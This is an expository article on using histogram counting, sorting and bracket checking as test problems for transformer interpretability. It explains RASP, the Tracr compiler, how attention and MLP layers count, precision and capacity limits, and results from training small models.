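# Sorting, token counting and bracket checking as test problems for transformer interpretability

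## The three problems and the parts of a transformer

Researchers use three small problems to study how transformers compute: counting how often each symbol occurs in a sequence, sorting the sequence, and checking whether its brackets balance. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts automatically. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, a transformer can do a task well without its developers knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

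In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) brought the three problems together by solving each one in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer, and demonstrated it on counting, sorting and bracket checking.

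### What each problem asks

The input is always a sequence of tokens, the units a transformer processes. In these problems a token is usually a single character, whereas in a language model it is a word or a piece of a word. The output has one value for each input token.

The histogram task is to count, at each position, how many times that position's token occurs in the whole input. For "hello" the answer is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Lindner and colleagues' main example is a closely related task, computing the fraction of tokens up to and including each position that are "x". For "xacx" the answer is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. A transformer can compute the fraction much more easily than the count because of the arithmetic of attention, even though the two are nearly the same mathematically.

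Sorting turns "cba" into "abc". The first output position must hold the smallest token, wherever that token appeared in the input. If a token occurs more than once, the program also needs a rule for ties. Weiss and colleagues put the earlier copy first.

Bracket checking has several versions with easily confused names. Dyck-1 is the set of balanced strings over one pair of brackets. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) defines a string as balanced if every prefix contains at least as many opening as closing brackets and the totals are equal. The string "())(" meets the second condition but fails the first, because its first three characters contain more closing than opening brackets. So even with one type of bracket, checking balance requires looking at order as well as totals.

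Dyck-n allows n types of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the type of the most recent bracket still open. The string "([)]" is not in Dyck-2, because the ")" comes while "[" is the most recent bracket still open. It is in Shuffle-Dyck, an easier set in which each type need only balance on its own. A Dyck-2 checker that ignored bracket type would wrongly accept "([)]" because, without types, it has the same pattern as "(())".

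Bounded-depth Dyck keeps the full matching rule but limits nesting depth. The string "([])" belongs to Dyck-2, but a limit of one level excludes it. The limit caps how many open brackets a checker has to remember at once. Published names do not always match these definitions. The program that Lindner and colleagues label "dyck-n" is a Shuffle-Dyck checker, because it keeps a separate balance for each bracket type and so accepts "([)]".

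A bracket checker can classify the whole string once or classify each prefix in turn. Weiss and colleagues chose to classify each prefix in their Dyck experiments, using T if it is balanced, P if adding more brackets could balance it, and F if no added brackets could. For "()())", the correct output is P, T, P, T, F.

### The residual stream, attention heads and MLP layers

For each position in the input a transformer keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers. At the start this vector encodes the token and, in the models that concern us here, its place in the sequence. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer contains one or more attention heads followed by an MLP layer, and each of these reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language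 Models*, write the update for position i at layer l as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where h is the vector, a the contribution of the attention heads and f that of the MLP layer. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds stays there for later components unless one of them cancels it.

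Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head does two jobs, and two matrices describe them. Write x for the table whose rows are the residual stream vectors, one row per position. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") produces a score for every pair of positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{T})$$

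Softmax works on one row at a time. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so all the weights are positive and each row sums to 1. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Scores of 10, 10 and 0 become weights of almost 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so a head with large enough parameters can come close to a yes-or-no selection.

The OV matrix ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to, and in what form. The head's complete output is

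$$A\,x\,W_{OV}$$

and if a layer has several heads, their outputs simply add up. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are separable: which position a head draws on is one question, and what it carries over from there is another. An interpretation of a head has to answer both. A picture of the attention weights, which is the easiest thing to plot, answers only the first.

Because the weights in a row sum to 1, a head returns a weighted average. Suppose the residual stream holds a 1 wherever the token is "x" and a 0 elsewhere, and a head attends equally to all positions. The head then returns the fraction of tokens that are "x", not their number. One "x" among two tokens and two among four both give 1/2, so a transformer needs more than this average to count them.

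The MLP layer transforms each position on its own, with the same weights everywhere. In the notation of Lindner and colleagues it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(x\,W_1)\,W_2$$

where σ is a simple nonlinear function, in their case one that replaces negative numbers by zero. With enough hidden units an MLP layer can approximate practically any function of the vector in front of it. It has no access to the vector next door. The division of labour follows from that: heads gather and average, MLP layers do arithmetic and logic on what the heads have gathered.

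The BOS token (for "beginning of sequence") also affects all three problems. It is a fixed token at the start of every input, which Weiss and colleagues print as "§". Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head always has to attend to something, and it can attend to the BOS token harmlessly when no other position qualifies. The token is also a useful reference point for counting because it appears exactly once in every input.

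The direction of attention also affects which problems a transformer can solve. Under bidirectional attention, a head can draw on every position. Under causal attention, which most language models use because they learn to predict the next token, position i can draw only on positions up to i. At the first "l" of "hello", a causal model has no information about the second, so a head that attends to matching tokens supports only the running count 1, 1, 1, 2, 1. Sorting fails at the first output position, because the smallest token may come last. The fraction of "x" so far and the running bracket verdict depend only on the prefix, so causal attention is enough for them. RASP assumes bidirectional attention by default. Lindner and colleagues use it for the models in the main part of their paper, though their compiler also has a causal setting.

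### RASP on a four-letter input

A RASP program starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds new sequences from them.

Elementwise operations act at each position separately. For example, applying `tokens == "x"` to "xacx" gives 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means true. These operations correspond to MLP layers, and RASP puts no real restriction on them.

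To move anything between positions a program needs `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares two sequences by a rule such as "equal" or "less than" and returns a square matrix of yes-or-no entries, which corresponds to an attention pattern. For the fraction of "x" so far, the rule is that a position selects every index no larger than its own. On "xacx" this gives:

| | x (0) | a (1) | c (2) | x (3) |
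|---|---|---|---|---|
| position 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| position 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| position 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| position 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

`aggregate` then takes this matrix and a sequence of values, and for each row averages the values in the selected columns. With the values 1, 0, 0, 1, the four rows give 1, (1 + 0)/2, (1 + 0 + 0)/3 and (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4, which equal the required 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In a transformer, the selection matrix would come from a head's QK matrix, and the head's OV matrix would carry the 1s and 0s to the output.

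RASP also has `selector_width`, which returns how many positions each position selected. If each position selects every position with the same token as its own, `selector_width` returns the histogram, which is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello". It is convenient but adds no power to the language, since Weiss and colleagues build it from `select`, `aggregate` and some arithmetic.

RASP has no loop whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It therefore can't express the textbook method of sorting, which swaps neighbours until everything is in order. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) gives sorting as its example of an algorithm that has to be written in an unconventional way in RASP. Each selection must also be decided for one pair of positions at a time.

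RASP's selections are yes or no, whereas a real attention head can spread its attention in any proportions. Lindner and colleagues list this among the limits on which algorithms RASP can express. A trained transformer may use a method that has no neat RASP equivalent.

### Why researchers keep returning to these problems

A short program can compute the correct output for any input to each of the three problems. Researchers can therefore generate as much training and test data as they like, including test sequences longer than any in training, which they use to measure length generalisation. Language text, by contrast, has to be collected, and it seldom has a single correct next word.

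Bracket data still needs to be generated with care. Of the 1,048,576 strings of twenty round brackets, only 16,796 balance, about 1.6 percent. With two types of bracket, the share falls to roughly 16 in a million. A model trained on uniformly random strings could score well by answering F nearly everywhere, so Weiss and colleagues biased their bracket data towards legal prefixes. They sampled uniformly for the other tasks.

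Small transformers can learn all three tasks. Weiss and colleagues first trained transformers of the sizes their RASP programs call for. These had at most three layers (GPT-3 has 96) and two heads per layer, with residual stream vectors of 256 numbers, and they learned from 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens. The best of four runs passed 99.5 percent accuracy on the histogram, on sorting and on both bracket tasks. A researcher can inspect every attention pattern in a model with two layers and one head in each. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) uses the same list of tasks to test a different way of getting readable models, with inputs of at most 16 tokens for brackets and 8 for the rest.

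Interpretability aims to explain how a model reaches its answer, and knowing the right answer is not enough for that. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). People would do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. For counting, sorting and brackets, a RASP program supplies one explicit mechanism to compare with what a trained model does. If the model's weights are instead built from the program, the mechanism is already known, and the paper lists tests on such models as one way to check whether an interpretability method gives true explanations.

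The three problems also test different parts of a transformer. Counting needs an attention head to compute an average and an MLP layer to turn it into a number. The RASP sorting program uses two attention steps in sequence, the first to find where each token belongs and the second to move it there. A model can avoid the second step when the set of possible tokens is limited, and the single-layer transformers that Weiss and colleagues trained sorted with an average accuracy of at least 99 percent. Bracket checking needs a running total, a check that the total never went below zero and, when there are several bracket types, a way to match each closer to its own opener. The RASP sorting program also uses counting to find each token's destination, so a method that fails on the histogram is unlikely to do better on sorting.

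Sharkey and colleagues use the phrase "streetlight interpretability" for studying tasks because they are simple to define and analyse. They argue that this gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. They also worry that work on toy models rewards methods that do not carry over to the systems that matter for safety. I think they are right that success on these problems does not show that a method will work on harder tasks or on those systems. The objection applies less to failure, because a method that cannot recover a known mechanism from a one-layer model has a defect, however artificial the test.

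### How large a transformer each program needs

A RASP program determines the size of a transformer that could run it. Each `aggregate` runs in an attention head, which must be in a later layer than any head whose results it depends on. Elementwise operations go into the MLP of the earliest layer where their inputs are ready. Two `aggregate` steps in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selection, so the Dyck-1 program can count opening and closing brackets with one head. The number of layers is the length of the longest chain of attention steps in which each depends on the one before.

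Weiss and colleagues report the sizes below for their own programs. These sizes are upper bounds. Each program shows that a transformer with that many layers and heads can solve the problem if its vectors are wide enough, but a more efficient method might need fewer.

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram, with BOS token | 1 | 1 |
| Histogram, without BOS token | 1 | 2 |
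| Sorting, with BOS token | 2 | 1 |
| Dyck-1, verdict for each prefix | 2 | 1 |
| Dyck-2, verdict for each prefix, with select-best | 3 | 1 |

The last row relies on select-best, an operation that RASP does not contain. It would keep only the highest-scoring position among those a selection allows, so a closing bracket could select the latest opener at its own depth. Real attention can favour higher-scoring positions through softmax. Without select-best, the RASP program has to number the brackets at each depth first, and it grows to four layers with up to two heads in each.

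## Counting with an attention head and an MLP layer

An attention head returns an average, so repeating the whole input doesn't change its output. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to show that a transformer layer with no information about position cannot count. Under bidirectional attention, the MLP layer receives the same vector for an "l" in "hello" as for an "l" in "hellohello", so it must give the same answer for both, although the correct counts are 2 and 4.

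The difficulty also appears in training. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a standard transformer scored only about 25 to 32 percent on counting the cells of each colour in a grid. The proposed explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot add up the matching cells. Softmax does rule out that direct sum, but counting is still possible. With a BOS token in front, "hello" and "hellohello" can be told apart because BOS is one of 6 tokens in the first and one of 11 in the second.

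### The count as the inverse of an average

Let w be the number of tokens that match the token at the current position, including itself. The head's QK matrix gives the same high score to the BOS token and to each of the w matches, and a much lower score to everything else. Softmax then divides the attention equally among 1 + w positions. The OV matrix takes the value 1 from the BOS token and 0 from every other position, so the head returns

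$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

and the MLP layer recovers the count with

$$w = \frac{1}{x} - 1$$

For "hello" the steps are:

| Position | Attends equally to | Head returns x | MLP returns 1/x − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | BOS, h | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | BOS, e | 1/2 | 1 |
| first l | BOS, both l's | 1/3 | 2 |
| second l | BOS, both l's | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | BOS, o | 1/2 | 1 |

The tokens that the head counts affect the result only by drawing attention away from the BOS token, so the signal from BOS weakens as their number grows. The head copies nothing from the counted tokens.

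The same two steps compute `selector_width` for any selection a head can make. If a position selects nothing, all its attention goes to BOS, x is 1 and the count is 0. Lindner and colleagues' compiler treats `selector_width` as a basic operation and turns it into one attention head and one MLP layer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a variant of RASP that reverses the order of definition by making the width a core function and defining the average as a sum divided by the width.

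Trained models use the BOS token in similar ways. In *Contextual Counting* (2024), a trained head attended only to the BOS token and the tokens to be counted. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) also reports that BOS has a special role in a learned counting model.

### How much precision counting needs

Counts of 1 and 2 give the head outputs 1/2 and 1/3, which are easy to tell apart. Counts of 99 and 100 give 1/100 and 1/101, which differ by about 0.0001. In general the gap between neighbouring counts is

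$$\frac{1}{1+w} - \frac{1}{2+w} = \frac{1}{(1+w)(2+w)}$$

so it shrinks with the square of the count. Taking the inverse magnifies any error in x by about (1 + w)². At a count of 99, an error of 0.00005 in x is enough to move the result by half a unit, which is the point where rounding to the nearest whole number fails.

Computers store x with a limited number of significant digits. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits after the leading 1, according to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026). Another 16-bit format, FP16, keeps 10. In BF16, 1/100 and 1/101 have different values, but the outputs for counts of 189 and 190 round to the same value, and no MLP layer can then separate them. In FP16, the first such collision comes at a count of around 1,460. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes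 that 16-bit models usually carry out the sums inside a large matrix multiplication in 32 bits. This keeps the average accurate, but the collision still happens when the model rounds the result to 16 bits before the MLP layer uses it.

Language models can have trouble counting much sooner. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They prove that if positional information fades with distance, the two vectors at the final position become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. They then asked Gemma 7B, an openly available language model, to count the ones in strings of ones. For strings that differed in length by one, the difference between the final vectors was already near the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50.

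Attention to the wrong tokens adds a second error. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so if matches score T and other tokens score 0, each of the others still draws e^(−T) times as much attention as a match. For an input of n tokens, the formula 1/x − 1 then gives

$$w + (n-w)\,e^{-T}$$

With T = 5 and two matches among 1,000 tokens, the result is about 8.7 instead of 2. Yehudai and colleagues show that T must grow with the logarithm of the input length to prevent this error, and must be larger still if the vectors for different tokens overlap. Lindner and colleagues multiply the scores by 100 by default, which makes the error negligible at any realistic input length.

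The MLP layer also needs enough hidden units to approximate 1/x. If its nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, its output is piecewise linear in x, and each hidden unit can add one bend. Yehudai and colleagues give a construction with four hidden units for every possible count. They also state that the number of units must grow in proportion to the input length, because the approximation needs a new bend every three counts or so. Their proof fails for large counts. For example, the line 179.55 − 8019x stays within 0.45 of 1/x for all nineteen counts from 81 (x = 1/81) to 99 (x = 1/99), so rounding its output gives the right count. The number of counts that one piece can cover grows with the square root of the count, so the number of pieces needs to grow only with the square root of the largest count. The steepness of the line is the more serious problem, since a slope of about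 −8,000 multiplies every rounding error in x by about 8,000.

A model that only has to name the count can do without the MLP layer. A transformer's last step gives each possible answer a score and outputs the answer with the highest. Suppose the score for answer k is

$$k(1-x) - \frac{k^2}{2}\,x$$

This is largest at k = w. For x = 1/3, the answers 1, 2 and 3 score 0.50, 0.67 and 0.50, so the model outputs 2. For each k the expression is linear in x, so a single matrix can compute all the scores. This method still needs the same precision in x. The trained models in *Contextual Counting* had no MLP layer and chose their answers using linear scores of this general kind. A program that uses the count in a later layer still needs the MLP layer to write the count into the residual stream.

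### Counting without a BOS token

Without a BOS token, any position might be in the selection, so the program by Weiss and colleagues uses the first position instead. One head attends to the matching tokens and to the first position, whether or not it matches, and takes the value 1 from there. The inverse of the output is the number of positions attended to, and subtracting 1 removes the first position from the count.

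That subtraction gives the wrong count if the first token was a match. In "hello", an "l" attends to the "h" and both l's, so the result is correctly 3 − 1 = 2. The "h" attends only to itself, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0 when it should be 1. The first head's output does not distinguish these cases, so a second head checks whether the selection includes the first position, and the program adds 1 if it does. With a BOS token the correction is always the same, so one head is enough.

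A real attention head has trouble with this program because it has to attend to a position if the token matches *or* if the position is the first, and a position that meets both conditions gets the sum of both scores. In "hhe", the first "h" meets both conditions when the head attends from either "h". Under the scaling that Lindner and colleagues use, it would score 200 and the second "h" 100, so it would get almost all the attention. The program would then return 1 instead of 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that a single QK matrix cannot in general combine two selections with "or". The BOS token avoids the conflict because it never matches an ordinary token.

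If the alphabet is known in advance, one head can compute the histogram without BOS. It attends equally to every position and returns the fraction of the input that each letter makes up, along with the average of a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. In "hello", the fraction for "l" is 2/5 and the marker's average is 1/5, or 1 divided by the input length. Dividing 2/5 by 1/5 gives 2, the number of times "l" appears. Yehudai and colleagues prove a similar result for one head when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the alphabet has tokens. The histogram task therefore doesn't require the second head that the `selector_width` program needs.

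### Three programs that use averages and counts

`frac_prevs`, the program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", needs only the average. For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Multiplying each fraction by the number of tokens so far gives the running count 1, 1, 1, 2. This needs no BOS token, because the position number is already the denominator.

A running count is also less sensitive to error when the count is large. At the hundredth position, neighbouring counts give fractions that differ by 1/100, whereas the BOS method's outputs for counts of 99 and 100 differ by about 1/10,000. Some programs work without the multiplication. In *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), a head spreads its attention evenly over all positions up to the current one and returns the running count divided by the number of positions. Averaging a marker on the start token in the same way gives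 1 divided by that number. A later layer can test whether the count exceeds 3 by comparing the first value with three times the second.

The double-histogram task is to output, at each position, how many different tokens occur exactly as often as the token there. The program by Weiss and colleagues uses `selector_width` twice. In the first layer, one head computes the ordinary histogram, while another detects whether the same token has appeared earlier. In the second layer, each position selects the first occurrences of all tokens whose count equals its own, and `selector_width` counts them.

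| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First occurrence | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Double histogram | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the program did not restrict the selection to first occurrences, each "l" would select both l's and get 2. The second layer selects by equality, so it also depends on exact counts from the first. Lindner and colleagues' compiler stores such a count as one of a fixed list of categories, each with its own dimension in the residual stream, so that a QK matrix can compare two counts for equality.

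The most-frequent-token task lists the different tokens from most to least frequent and fills the remaining positions with BOS. For "hello" the output is l, h, e, o and one BOS. The program uses the histogram counts as sorting keys and breaks ties by original order. It subtracts 20,000 from the key of each later occurrence of a token, which moves the repeats to the end, and replaces them with BOS. Weiss and colleagues' printed sorting routine puts the smallest key first, so the program produces the intended order only if the signs of the keys are reversed. The full program needs three layers with up to two heads each. The first computes the counts, the second works out each token's destination and the third moves the tokens there.

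### Testing the predicted sizes by training

Weiss and colleagues tested whether transformers of the sizes their RASP programs predicted can learn the tasks from examples, and whether smaller ones do worse. For each task they trained four transformers of the predicted size with different learning-rate settings. Each MLP layer had 512 hidden units. They trained each transformer for 100 passes over 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens and tested it on another 1,000.

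The best models scored 100 percent on the histogram with BOS, 99.97 percent without it, 99.58 percent on the double histogram and 95.99 percent on the most-frequent-token task. The researchers then repeated the training with one head fewer per layer, with one layer fewer, and with one layer fewer but twice as many heads. In the last case they also doubled the width of the vectors, so that each head kept the same share. The average accuracies on the counting tasks were:

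| Task | Predicted size | At predicted size | One head fewer per layer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, without BOS | 1 layer, 2 heads | 99.9% | 91.9% | – | – |
| Double histogram | 2 layers, 2 heads | 99.0% | 73.5% | 40.5% | 83.5% |
| Most frequent token | 3 layers, 2 heads | 93.9% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 90.2% |

The histogram with BOS is not in the table because its program already uses a single layer and a single head.

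The double histogram results support the predictions most clearly. Removing a layer reduced accuracy far more than removing a head, as one would expect when the second count depends on the first. But doubling the heads and the width raised the one-layer models' accuracy from 40.5 to 83.5 percent. Extra width can therefore make up for much of the missing layer, though those models were still far from solving the task.

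A drop in accuracy can mean that a smaller transformer cannot represent a solution, or that training did not find one. The histogram task without BOS looks like the second case. Uniform attention allows a one-head solution for a known alphabet, and 256-dimensional vectors had ample room for the 26 letters in the test. The fall to 91.9 percent therefore does not show that two heads are necessary.

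The most-frequent-token results support the same conclusion. Even the best model of the predicted size made errors on about 4 percent of the outputs. Weiss and colleagues trained another transformer with the same number of layers and heads for 250 passes, adding a penalty when its attention patterns differed from those of the RASP program, and it reached 99.9 percent accuracy. The predicted size was therefore sufficient, but ordinary training for 100 passes had not found such an accurate solution.

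The test also provides little evidence about large counts. The researchers drew the letters uniformly, so an input of 100 letters contains about four copies of each, and counts above 12 are rare. The models mostly had to separate values such as 1/5 and 1/6, so high accuracy doesn't show that they could tell a count of 99 from 100.

### What a matching attention pattern proves

For the histogram with BOS, Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on the correct outputs alone and compared its attention pattern with the one the RASP program predicts. On the input "aabbaabb", its head attended to the BOS token and to the tokens that matched the current one, much as in the program. This is good evidence that the model selects the same positions as the program on that input. The match for the double histogram is weaker evidence about what transformers learn by themselves, because the model shown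 was penalised during training for departing from the program's attention patterns. The match does show that a transformer can carry out the program and reach 99.9 percent accuracy that way.

A trained model can succeed even when its attention differs from that of the RASP program for the same task. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to reverse its input. The RASP program for this task first computes the input's length by attending equally to every position. The trained model's first head attended most to the last position instead, but the model still reached 99.99 percent accuracy.

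Even an exact match in attention pattern does not show what the head copies. In the RASP program, the head copies a 1 from BOS and returns 1/(1 + w). A head with the same attention pattern could instead copy a 1 from each matching token and nothing from BOS, returning w/(1 + w). The MLP layer can recover the count from either number. To tell the two designs apart, a researcher has to examine the OV matrix or change what the head receives. For example, setting the value copied from BOS to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed would make the count unrecoverable in the first design and have no effect on the second.

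## How trained transformers count

The last section described two ways to count. A head can attend to the copies of the current token, or it can attend equally to every position and return each token type's share of the input. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) analyses both methods on the histogram task in single-layer models.

Four sizes matter in these models: the number of token types T, the sequence length L, the width d of the residual stream vectors and the number p of hidden units in the MLP layer. The models also differ in how the head mixes positions. With dot-product mixing, the head uses a QK matrix to compute the weights from the tokens. With fixed mixing, the head learns the weights in training and uses the same ones for every input. Either kind can be used with or without softmax, and some of the models have a BOS token.

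### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

Suppose each token type has its own dimension, so that equal tokens have a dot product of 1 and different tokens 0. With dot-product mixing and no softmax, the head at an "l" in "hello" adds the vectors of both l's, which puts a 2 in the "l" dimension. The residual stream already holds a 1 there for the token itself, so the total is 3. A single hidden unit that sums all the dimensions therefore gets 1 + w for any token that appears w times. Behrens and colleagues call this relation-based counting.

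This version fails with softmax because the attention weights sum to 1, so the dimensions add up to 2 whatever the count. Adding a BOS token fixes this. Its share of the attention, 1/(1 + w), always appears along the same direction, so one hidden unit can again read it.

Inventory-based counting works even with fixed mixing, where the head cannot compare tokens. In "hello", every position receives the same inventory of fractions, 2/5 for "l" and 1/5 for each other letter. The MLP layer can pick out the current token's entry because the residual stream adds 1 to it. At an "l", the "l" entry becomes 7/5 while the others stay below 1. If the MLP layer has one hidden unit per token type, each unit can subtract 1 from its entry and replace a negative result with zero. Only the "l" unit is then active, with the value 2/5, and multiplying by the length, 5, gives the count of 2.

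If d is at least T, these constructions need the following numbers of hidden units:

| Mixing | Softmax | BOS | Where the count appears | Hidden units that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | no | no | Size of the token's own vector | 1 |
| Dot-product | yes | yes | Share of attention on BOS | 1 |
| Dot-product | yes | no | Entry for the current token | T |
| Fixed | yes or no | no | Entry for the current token | T |

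The two strategies should look different in the weights. In relation-based counting, the QK matrix gives equal tokens higher scores than unequal ones, and the MLP layer treats all token types alike. In inventory-based counting, each hidden unit responds to one token type, and attention can be completely flat, so a flat attention pattern in a counting model doesn't show that the head is unused. Behrens and colleagues found evidence of both strategies in their trained models.

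A model with enough hidden units can use either strategy. The histogram model that Weiss and colleagues trained with a BOS token had 512 hidden units for 26 letters, more than enough for the inventory strategy, but its attention head attended to matching tokens.

### When there are more token types than dimensions

If T is larger than d, the token vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, and some of them overlap. Take three token types in two dimensions:

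$$A = (1, 0), \quad B = (0, 1), \quad C = (0.6, 0.8)$$

For the input "ACCC" the vectors sum to (2.8, 2.4). The first dimension should hold the count of A, which is 1, but each C adds 0.6 to it. In this case an MLP layer could still recover the three counts, because the two sums and the known length determine them.

With some other vectors, the count cannot be recovered. If C is (0.5, 0.5), the inputs "AAB" and "ACC" both sum to (2, 1). The correct count at the first A is 2 in "AAB" and 1 in "ACC", but the MLP layer receives the same vector in both cases, so it gives the same answer.

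Softmax becomes an advantage here because it suppresses the overlapping tokens before the head adds anything up, whereas an inventory adds everything up first. In the earlier example with C = (0.6, 0.8), we can add a BOS token and have the QK matrix multiply all dot products by 10. At the A in "ACCC", the A and the BOS token then score 10 and each C scores 6, so each C gets e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, times as much attention as the A. The inverse formula from the last section gives a count of about 1.05, which rounds to the correct answer of 1.

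Relation-based counting can therefore work with far fewer dimensions than token types. Five dimensions are enough to give each of 32 token types a different pattern of +1 and −1. The dot product is then 5 between equal tokens and at most 3 between different ones, so a large enough multiplier makes each token attend almost only to tokens equal to itself. Behrens and colleagues prove that exact solutions exist with fewer dimensions than token types (d < T). By their formulas, 8 dimensions are enough for 32 token types and sequences of 10.

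### Capacity limits in theory and in training

Yehudai and colleagues study the same two strategies, calling the inventory the "histogram" solution and the comparison "CountAttend". For the inventory they calculate how much overlap is unavoidable. Once there are at least twice as many token types as dimensions, some pair of unit-length vectors has a dot product of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d-1}}$$

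in size. With 64 dimensions this is about 0.089, so a hundred copies of one token can shift the inventory's count of another by about 9.

They also prove a limit for transformers of any depth. Consider inputs made of N copies of one token followed by a single query token, which the model has to count. If the query token is the same as the others, the answer is larger by N than if it is different. The more token types there are in a given number of dimensions, the closer together the nearest two vectors must lie, and a network that amplifies small differences only moderately cannot give answers N apart for two nearly identical inputs. The resulting bound is

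$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{N}{2} - \frac{K R}{T^{1/d} - 1}$$

where K limits how strongly the network can amplify a difference and R is the length of the longest token vector.

Vectors of length at most R are never more than 2R apart, which alone gives an error of at least N/2 − KR. The theorem improves on this bound only when T exceeds 2 to the power d, which for 64 dimensions means more than 10¹⁹ token types. It shows that either the width must grow with the logarithm of the alphabet size or the weights must grow, and the patterns of +1 and −1 achieve logarithmic width. It does not establish a barrier at d = T, although the paper describes a sharp transition there. Below that width, the clean version of the inventory, with one dimension per token type, is no longer possible.

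A stricter limit applies to finding how often the most frequent token occurs. Suppose each half of an input lists a set of tokens without repeats. The highest count is 2 if the two sets share a token and 1 if they do not. In a one-layer transformer, information about the first half can reach the last position only through the attention heads, which carry roughly d × h × b bits for h heads and b bits per number. Communication theory shows that deciding whether two sets overlap can take a number of bits proportional to their size. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that d × h × b must grow in proportion to the alphabet or the input length, whichever is smaller. An MLP layer of any size can't compensate for too few bits. The argument doesn't carry over to deeper models, where every position can pass on partial results.

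In their training experiments, Yehudai and colleagues varied the width from 16 to 64, the alphabet from 16 to 512 token types and the length from 50 to 200. They divided each model's error by the expected count, because a larger alphabet makes every count smaller. The error rose steadily with the alphabet until the models did no better than always guessing the average. Wider vectors, more layers and more heads all delayed the rise. The results support the idea that crowded vectors make counting harder to learn, but performance declined steadily, whereas the paper's conclusion describes a sharp drop at d = T.

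The researchers also trained models on sequences of 50 tokens and tested them on up to 400. The error jumped as soon as the length passed 50. But their small decoder models learned a separate vector for each position, and the vectors for positions beyond 50 would have been untrained, so the test cannot show whether the counting method itself would have worked on longer sequences.

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, give stronger evidence that a trained model can count without having learned a general method. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large to count the x's in strings of x's and y's. It reached 99.8 percent accuracy on strings like those in training, but 3.5 percent on strings three times as long. Accuracy also fell to 3.0 percent when they replaced every "y" with "z", which doesn't change the number of x's. They trained another copy to encode the variables of a compiled RASP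 counting program in its residual stream, but it reached only 2.8 percent on the longer strings.

### What softmax attention can count exactly

Failures in training leave open which counting programs a transformer could run if someone chose its weights well. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang define a variant of RASP, called C-RASP, whose programs softmax attention can run on inputs of any length. A C-RASP program computes values at each position i that are either true or false or whole numbers. Its central operation is

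$$C(i) = \#[\,j \le i\,]\;P(j)$$

which counts the positions up to i where some condition P holds. The program can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". The temporal counting logic $K_t[\#]$ expresses the same programs as formulas, with earlier positions playing the part of the past. Yang and Chiang prove that the two can recognise exactly the same sets of strings.

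Counts can be nested. Consider strings such as "aabbcc", with a block of a's, then equally many b's and equally many c's. A program can accept exactly these strings by checking three conditions at the last position:

- The totals of a's, b's and c's are equal.
- The number of b's with no "c" before them equals the total number of b's.
- The number of a's with no "b" or "c" before them equals the total number of a's.

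The string "aabcbc" passes the first and third checks but fails the second, because only one of its two b's comes before the first "c". To tell whether a "b" has a "c" before it, the program has to count the c's before that position. It must do this before it can count the b's that qualify, so a transformer needs a second attention layer.

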